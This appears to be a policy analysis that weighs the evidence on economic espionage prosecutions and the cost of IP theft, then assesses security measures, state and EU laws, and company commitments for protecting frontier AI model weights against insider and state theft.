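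### Who faces charges under the Economic Espionage Act

The most useful studies avoid this problem by looking only at people charged with trade secret theft or economic espionage. The first was *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* by Andrew Kim, an American lawyer (2018). He searched federal court records and inferred defendants' ethnicity from their names, because the records do not usually state it. He extended the work with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation that campaigns against discrimination, in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021). In a separate study, the economists Hanming Fang and Ming Li added cases from press releases.

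| | Kim, 2018 | Kim, 2021 | Fang and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1996 to July 2015 | 1996 to 2020 | 1996 to June 2021 |
| Cases | 136 | 190 | 253 |
| Defendants | 187 | 276 | 419, including 35 companies |
| Alleged beneficiary in China | 34% of cases | 46% of defendants | 36% of cases |
| Alleged beneficiary in the United States | 48% of cases | 42% of defendants | 51% of cases |
| Failed prosecutions of Chinese-named defendants | 21% | 25% | 30% |
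| Failed prosecutions in the comparison group | 11% | 11% | 18% |

The 2021 studies report different shares for China mostly because they count different things. Cases linked to China tend to have more defendants. Fang and Li found 183 defendants in cases that allegedly benefited China and 186 in cases that allegedly benefited the United States, so counting defendants gives the two countries nearly equal shares, as it did for Kim.

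The Justice Department gave higher figures in 2020, when it said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state and that around 60% of its trade secret cases had "at least some nexus to China". A case might meet that second description because the defendant had a Chinese business contact, even if he stole for an American company. The studies also include the years before 2009, when far fewer defendants had Chinese names. The department's figures could therefore be accurate without showing that most trade secret theft benefits China.

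In Kim's first study, the share of defendants with Chinese names was 17% through 2008 and 52% from 2009 on. The share may have risen because Chinese companies began stealing more or because investigators began looking for them. Kim compared the second possibility to police searching black drivers more often, finding more drugs on them, and taking this as a reason to keep searching. He acknowledged that his data could not rule out a real increase in Chinese espionage.

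Publicity then makes the Chinese share of defendants look larger. Kim found that the Justice Department issued press releases about 83% of defendants with Chinese names but only 51% of those with Western names. His 2021 sample had 104 defendants with Chinese names and 137 with Western ones, so Chinese names made up 43% of these two groups. At those rates, the press releases would cover about 86 defendants with Chinese names and 70 with Western ones, raising the Chinese share to 55%. Journalists and think tanks that collect cases from announcements start with this distortion.

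### What the failed prosecutions suggest

Prosecutions of defendants with Chinese names fail more often, which suggests that some public cases are not thefts. Kim counted a prosecution as failed if the defendant was never convicted or was convicted only of an offence such as lying to investigators. Fang and Li, who counted dismissals and acquittals, argued that if prosecutors need less evidence to charge someone with a Chinese name, more of those cases should fail.

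Another possible explanation is that prosecutors find it harder to get documents and witnesses from China, which would weaken even well-founded cases. Fang and Li's failure rates also exclude 33 fugitives, 24 of whom had Chinese names. If all 33 had stayed and been found guilty, the failure rates would have been about 24% for Chinese-named defendants and 17% for the rest, narrowing the gap from 12 percentage points to seven. But people may flee because they expect unfair treatment, so flight does not prove guilt.

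Chinese-named defendants who were convicted also received longer prison sentences, which could mean that they had stolen more valuable secrets. Fang and Li found some evidence against this. Victims' share prices reacted less to the filing of charges when the defendants were Chinese. But investors may find it hard to judge what a distant competitor could do with a secret.

Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, criticised Kim's methods and argued that nationality, not ethnicity, predicts these thefts. CSIS reached a similar view, calling Americans of Chinese descent "very unlikely to be recruited". Kim's treatment of nationality is a weakness because he assumed that defendants were American unless an indictment or press release identified them as foreign. He therefore classed 51% of those of Chinese descent as US citizens, whereas Fang and Li, who read more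 of the court documents, identified only 36% of Chinese-named defendants as citizens. Kim found that up to a third of accused Asian Americans may have been innocent, but some of the people he counted as Asian American could have been foreign nationals.

These disputes matter greatly to the people accused, but much less to an estimate of total theft. If a quarter of prosecutions are mistaken, 100 public cases represent 75 thefts. But lowering the assumed share of thefts that become public from 10% to 1% multiplies the estimate by ten.

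### The $600 billion estimate

Some writers avoid counting thefts and cite their cost. The best-known figure comes from the IP Commission, which estimated in 2017 that intellectual property theft cost the American economy between $225 billion and $600 billion a year. It added three amounts:

- $29 billion for counterfeit goods.
- $18 billion for pirated software.
- $180 billion to $540 billion for trade secrets.

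Trade secrets make up about four fifths of the low estimate and more than nine tenths of the high one. The commission calculated them as 1% to 3% of US economic output, a range it took from a 2014 study by the organisation CREATe.org and the accounting firm PwC. *The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber* (China IPR, 2019), by Mark Cohen, a former US intellectual property attaché in Beijing, quoted a critic who objected that the range came from "proxy modeling" based on activities such as drug trafficking, corruption and fraud. Nobody had added up the value of known stolen secrets. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* also traced the trade secret estimate to the 2014 study and noted that it had been seriously questioned.

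The commission's total covers theft by anyone, but people often quote it as the cost of Chinese theft. One defense of this is that 87% of the counterfeit goods American customs officers seized came from China and Hong Kong. Cohen objected that seizures do not measure the theft of trade secrets. In 2017 the goods officers seized most often were clothes, watches and shoes.

Other estimates differ widely. In 2010 the US International Trade Commission put the losses from infringement in China at $48.2 billion, within a range of $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion. Most of the total was lost sales, and the range was wide because many companies could not calculate their losses. CSIS's *How Much Have the Chinese Actually Taken?* put the cost of Chinese cyber espionage at $20 billion to $30 billion a year, and perhaps $600 billion over more than two decades. Other sources give $600 billion as the loss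 for a single year.

The Cipher Brief's *The U.S. Needs a More Accurate Estimate of China’s Commercial Espionage* argued that even a cost estimate of $225 billion to $600 billion was grossly understated. The real cost could be higher, since companies miss some thefts. But without data on those thefts, a higher figure is as hard to establish as a lower one. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2010 that it could not produce a reliable estimate even for counterfeit and pirated goods.

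### The FBI's caseload

Wray's figure of about 2,000 active investigations in 2023 is an actual count, but an investigation begins with a suspicion, and the number also depends on how many agents the FBI assigns to China. Fang and Li found that prosecutors filed only about 10 to 15 cases a year under the Economic Espionage Act, including cases where the theft allegedly benefited American companies.

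The comparison is rough because investigations can last for years and some lead to other charges. Still, many of the 2,000 investigations must have ended without a public charge of trade secret theft. Agents may have found thefts they could not prove or reveal, or they may have found nothing. Advocates who cite the caseload as evidence of hidden espionage assume the thefts were real, but the failed prosecutions show that investigators can be wrong.

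### What the data can and cannot bound

More recent work has not solved the problem. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, described Chinese hacking, insider theft and collaboration as parts of "an elaborate espionage ecosystem". Evidence that China uses many methods does not show how often each succeeds. The main datasets also end between 2015 and 2023, before the cases that matter most for AI. Later court rulings can also change the counts, as the August 2026 ruling in Ding's case did.

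Convictions set a minimum for the number of thefts. Ding's convictions show that at least one engineer stole AI infrastructure secrets while planning to use them in China. No theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed, so the minimum there is still zero. The prosecution studies give a reasonable range for the Chinese share of federal cases since 1996, roughly a third to a half, but that range does not apply to thefts that never reached a court.

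Public cases don't establish a maximum number of thefts. If 10% of model weight thefts became public, thirty thefts would be unlikely to all stay hidden. If only 1% did, there would be about a 5% chance that nearly 300 thefts all stayed hidden. Estimates of the total number of thefts, the share directed by the Chinese state and the money lost all depend on rates that nobody has measured.

Laboratories could measure some of these rates. A company could hire testers to copy harmless files and record how many attempts its staff notice, although the result would apply only to thieves about as skilled as the testers. Companies could also confidentially report every theft they know of to an independent auditor. If they reported 20 thefts and the public knew of four, the auditor would know that one in five detected thefts had become public. This count would still omit thefts that no company noticed.

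## Which security measures the evidence supports

A laboratory can judge many security measures without knowing how common theft is. It can consider whether a measure would have hindered the people who took technology in past cases, and weigh that against the cost. The table gives rough ratings for seven measures that advocates have proposed. The row on theft of model weights relies on expert analysis because there is no confirmed case to examine.

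| | Monitoring and compartments for documents | Hardened storage of weights | Staff vetting | Limits on foreign nationals | Duty to report theft | Government help towards SL5 | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by insiders | Large effect | None | Some | Some | Only afterwards | Some | Some |
| Intrusion into office networks | Some | None | None | None | Warns others | Large effect | Some |
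| Distillation | None | None | None | None | Warns others | Some | Little |
| Weight theft | Some | Large effect | Some | Some | Warns others | Large effect | Some |
| Main cost | False alarms, slower collaboration | Engineering work, slower research | Delay, wrongly suspected staff | Lost researchers, discrimination | Staff time, legal exposure | Public money, dependence on agencies | Fees, more people with access |

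### Documents, weights and customer accounts

Better monitoring of documents would probably have hindered Ding more than any other measure. Google's software missed the text he pasted into a notes application, but software that compared that text with confidential documents might have caught him. Google could also have stopped work laptops from uploading files to personal accounts. Neither step would stop an employee from photographing a screen or copying details by hand, as a Samsung researcher allegedly did.

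Monitoring takes staff time as well as money. Google tracked about six million uploads and downloads a day, so a system that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would raise 600 false alarms daily. A company can reduce that number by concentrating on its most valuable documents, but it must first decide which those are.

Compartments, which restrict a project's documents to the people working on it, hinder intruders as well as insiders. The hacker who read OpenAI's employee forum in 2023 might have learned less if each project had kept its discussions separate. Compartments also get in the way of research, so they make more sense for a few important methods than for a whole company.

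The public cases offer no direct support for hardened storage of model weights, because none of the known thieves took weights. The support comes from RAND's analysis and from the harm a stolen model could do. Some of the protection takes little staff time. If 50 employees each request access to the weights twice a week, and a colleague spends five minutes approving each request, the approvals take about eight hours a week in total. Isolated networks are much more expensive.

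Stopping the known thefts from AI companies would not have required SL5. The argument for government help rests on RAND's judgement that a company alone cannot hold off a determined state. Gekker and colleagues reported that experts ranked partnerships between government and laboratories sixth in importance, partly because such partnerships could pay for security that no company could justify commercially.

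The same experts also ranked projects by cost-effectiveness, which changed the order considerably. A free collection of security tools and guidance came first, then specifications for the most demanding test attacks, then plans for responding to incidents. Confidential computing, fourth in importance, was not among the top six. A laboratory with a limited budget could reasonably start with the cheaper projects. However, some of the paper's authors work for a security company that sells test attacks and audits, and the paper recommends developing both.

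None of the seven measures does much against distillation. To counter it, companies need to check customers' identities and share information about suspicious accounts. The identity checks inconvenience honest customers and give companies more of their personal data.

### State and European law

Three American states have passed laws that deal with the security of model weights. They apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires such a company to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties", so it must cover insiders.

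New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains nearly the same duty. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that one chamber sent to the other before the governor signed the final law.

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for the most advanced models. A code of practice, which is voluntary according to Georgetown's CSET, explains how companies can meet them. The European Commission notes that the code's safety and security chapter concerns only a small number of companies.

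| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | Published in July 2025 |
| Duty on weights | Publish and follow a description of the protection | The same, "in detail" | The same as California | Provide adequate protection against unauthorised release, access and theft |
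| When a company must report a theft of weights | If it causes death or injury | If it causes death or injury | If it causes death or injury | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 5 days |

None of the three states sets a minimum level of security. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a hearing analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards. A company could presumably comply by accurately describing modest protections and then providing them.

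The fines are also small. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a company breaks its own framework. The original maximums were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company these duties cover, so the publicity may matter more to a large laboratory than the penalty.

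The European code calls for more, including measures for physical security and insider risks, ASIS International reported. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists measures that include protecting unreleased weights, preventing unauthorised network access and defending against insiders. The level of protection required depends on a "Security Goal" that sets out which attackers a company means to withstand. A company can therefore choose a modest goal and meet it with limited defences, unless European officials object.

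The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law. This makes sense as a way to prevent dangerous use, because a thief could download the better model instead. The exemption is harder to justify if the code is also meant to protect a company's investment, though the company has its own reasons to protect that.

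Deciding how precise such requirements should be is difficult. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended that governments start with broad principles, supervise companies closely and add specific rules as officials gain expertise. Specific rules are easier to enforce but can go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A few rules for protecting weights already seem safe to write. For example, requiring a second person to approve access is cheap, easy to check and unlikely to become a bad idea. Officials have much less basis for prescribing a design that would stop a leading state's hackers, because specialists disagree about what would work.

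### Reporting a theft

The state reporting duties would not have required companies to report any of the AI company thefts and breaches described so far. Ding took documents, the OpenAI hacker read a forum, and Mercor's attackers took training data. Even if a foreign intelligence agency copied a frontier model's weights, the company would have to report the theft under these provisions only if someone died or was hurt as a result. An agency that quietly used the model for hacking might never cause a reportable injury.

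Lawmakers in both California and New York had considered wider duties. According to the California committee's analysis, the bill's supporters limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm in order to address opponents' concerns. New York's original act, as posted on the State Senate's website, covered theft of weights that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no injury had occurred.

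Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would go further. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers theft of weights and attempted thefts that the developer thinks had a credible chance of success. Companies would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as an incident, even if no one is harmed. Both provisions concern weights, so a company might still not disclose the theft of a training method.

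A wider reporting duty could help other laboratories prevent further thefts, though it would not prevent the first one. It would also start to provide the data missing from estimates of hidden espionage. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing information about incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The main drawback for companies is the risk of lawsuits and embarrassment, which confidential reporting reduces. All three states already exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

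A duty to report thefts can discourage a company from looking for them, because it only has to report the ones it finds. Outside tests of the company's monitoring would make such neglect harder to hide.

### What legislators gave as their reasons

The espionage cases had no visible influence on the state laws. California's legislative findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not China, Ding or the theft of trade secrets. New York's findings are similar. The Illinois text contains no findings.

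Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, did not mention espionage in his statement to the California committee. In a release, his office justified the bill by citing the risk of weapons and loss of control, and said it would turn companies' voluntary commitments into law. The committee's analysis did warn of state-backed hackers, but as people who might use AI to attack others.

These laws therefore reflect the second argument for security, that dangerous models should stay under their developers' control. That focus helps explain why they cover weights but not chip designs or training methods. Protecting the kind of files Ding took would require a different law or depend on companies' own interest in guarding them.

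A June 2026 amendment from members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) listed the theft of AI by a "covered nation", a legal term that includes China, among the risks it addressed.

### What the companies promise

The state laws make a company's own promises matter more, because it can be fined for breaking them. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise less. California limits this a little by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

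On 14 May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy about which attackers the standard was meant to stop. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new wording excluded all state-compromised or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it meant the standard no longer covered the people best placed to steal the model weights.

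Anthropic (2026) replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. According to the summary *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It gave RAND's finding about SL5 as one reason, since a company cannot sensibly promise security it could not achieve without government help. The change makes the promises more realistic, but it also means nobody has promised the level of protection that Anthropic recommends for the industry.

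Google and OpenAI also link security to what a model can do. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended roughly SL2 on RAND's scale for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up AI research. RAND did not design SL2 to stop dishonest employees, although Google may do more than its framework recommends. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for stronger security once a model reached "High" capability, but it did not commit the company to a RAND level. Outsiders cannot easily tell from these documents which laboratory is most secure.

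### Vetting and nationality

A background check when Google hired Ding would probably have found nothing, because his talks with the recruiter in China began later. Checks during his employment could have found his second job and his hidden absences. His case is therefore stronger evidence for continued checks on employees' conduct than for screening by national origin.

Advocates of stricter hiring point to defence and space companies. According to NDTV, Coxon contrasted AI laboratories with SpaceXAI, which he said faces strict background checks and limits on hiring foreign nationals. US export rules restrict foreigners' access to military and space technology, but they treat permanent residents much like citizens, so a laboratory that copied these rules could still have hired Alfozan, a permanent resident.

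A ban on hiring Chinese citizens would have kept Ding out of Google and Xuechen Li out of xAI. It would not have stopped Anthony Levandowski, who took Google's self-driving car files, or Walter Liew, because both were US citizens.

The number of researchers affected could be very large. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers whose papers NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2022. Of the top researchers working in the United States, 38% had earned their first degree in China, up from 27% in 2019, and 37% had earned theirs in the United States. The widely quoted 38% figure covers universities as well as companies, and it measures where people studied, so it does not show how many of a laboratory's staff are Chinese citizens today.

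Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 380 of them Chinese citizens, and one of the 380 is a spy. A ban on Chinese citizens would remove 379 honest researchers along with the spy, and some might take their knowledge to China. If the laboratory instead vetted all 1,000 with a check that caught nine spies in ten but wrongly flagged 2% of honest staff, it would flag about 20 innocent people. But it could investigate each case individually.

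Even a loyal employee may be vulnerable to pressure through relatives in China, which gives laboratories some reason to consider nationality. But citizenship doesn't reliably show who has close family there, since an American citizen may have parents in Shanghai. Laboratories can address the danger more directly by asking people with access to the weights about foreign pressure and giving them a safe way to report it.

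Discrimination by national origin is also a legal risk, since federal law generally forbids it in employment. The China Initiative's failed prosecutions of academics suggest that fear of discrimination can do damage even when no one loses a job. Researchers who expect their colleagues to suspect them may leave, or may hesitate to report an approach by a foreign agent for fear of becoming suspects.

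Some proposals would restrict foreigners indirectly. The United States generally grants security clearances only to citizens, so the clearances that Aschenbrenner and Arnold wanted would exclude most foreign researchers from any work that required one. That may be acceptable for a small team guarding the weights of a very dangerous model, but the loss would be much greater if everyone developing training methods needed a clearance.

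Toner's preference for a "scalpel" fits the cases better. A laboratory can decide which jobs give access to weights or its best methods, vet everyone who applies for them, and keep watching for unusual copying, hidden second jobs and false statements about travel. Gekker and colleagues also recommended adapting personnel vetting to AI work. Such vetting and monitoring would still be intrusive, so the laboratory should tell employees what it monitors and let them contest mistakes.

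### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Tighter security can make it harder for outsiders to find out whether a model is dangerous. A company can cite the need for secrecy to withhold embarrassing test results. Restricting employees to their own part of a project also means that fewer of them see enough to notice a problem, and strict rules on leaks may deter those who do from reporting it.

Toner answers that safety information overlaps little with trade secrets. That is true of much of what the public needs to know, but it is least true of security, because a detailed account of how a laboratory protects its weights would help someone steal them.

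California and New York allow a company to publish redacted documents, leaving out trade secrets and details that would weaken its security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The full version is useful only if someone independent reads it, and neither state requires outside audits. California's lawmakers dropped a plan to require them starting in 2030.

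Illinois found a better compromise by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. This requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) called it the first such state requirement.

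A company can keep documents secret from the public and still let an auditor read them. Under the version of the bill that passed between the chambers, the auditor can read unredacted documents, but the company can require that this happen on its premises, restrict note-taking and forbid copying. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted report.

The company still chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the findings. Auditors also give spies more potential recruits, which is a good reason for the rules on copying.

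Another limitation is that the auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the law, which mostly means following its own framework. A laboratory with a weak security plan could therefore pass. Under the FRONTIER Act, government-licensed organisations would also judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate. This review would be more useful for protecting model weights, provided the reviewers include people who know how to break into a well-defended network.

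Whistleblowers can reveal problems that an auditor misses. SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and a company's failure to follow its published plan for protecting weights would count as a violation. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. It might not protect an engineer in another department who discovered that anyone could copy the weights.
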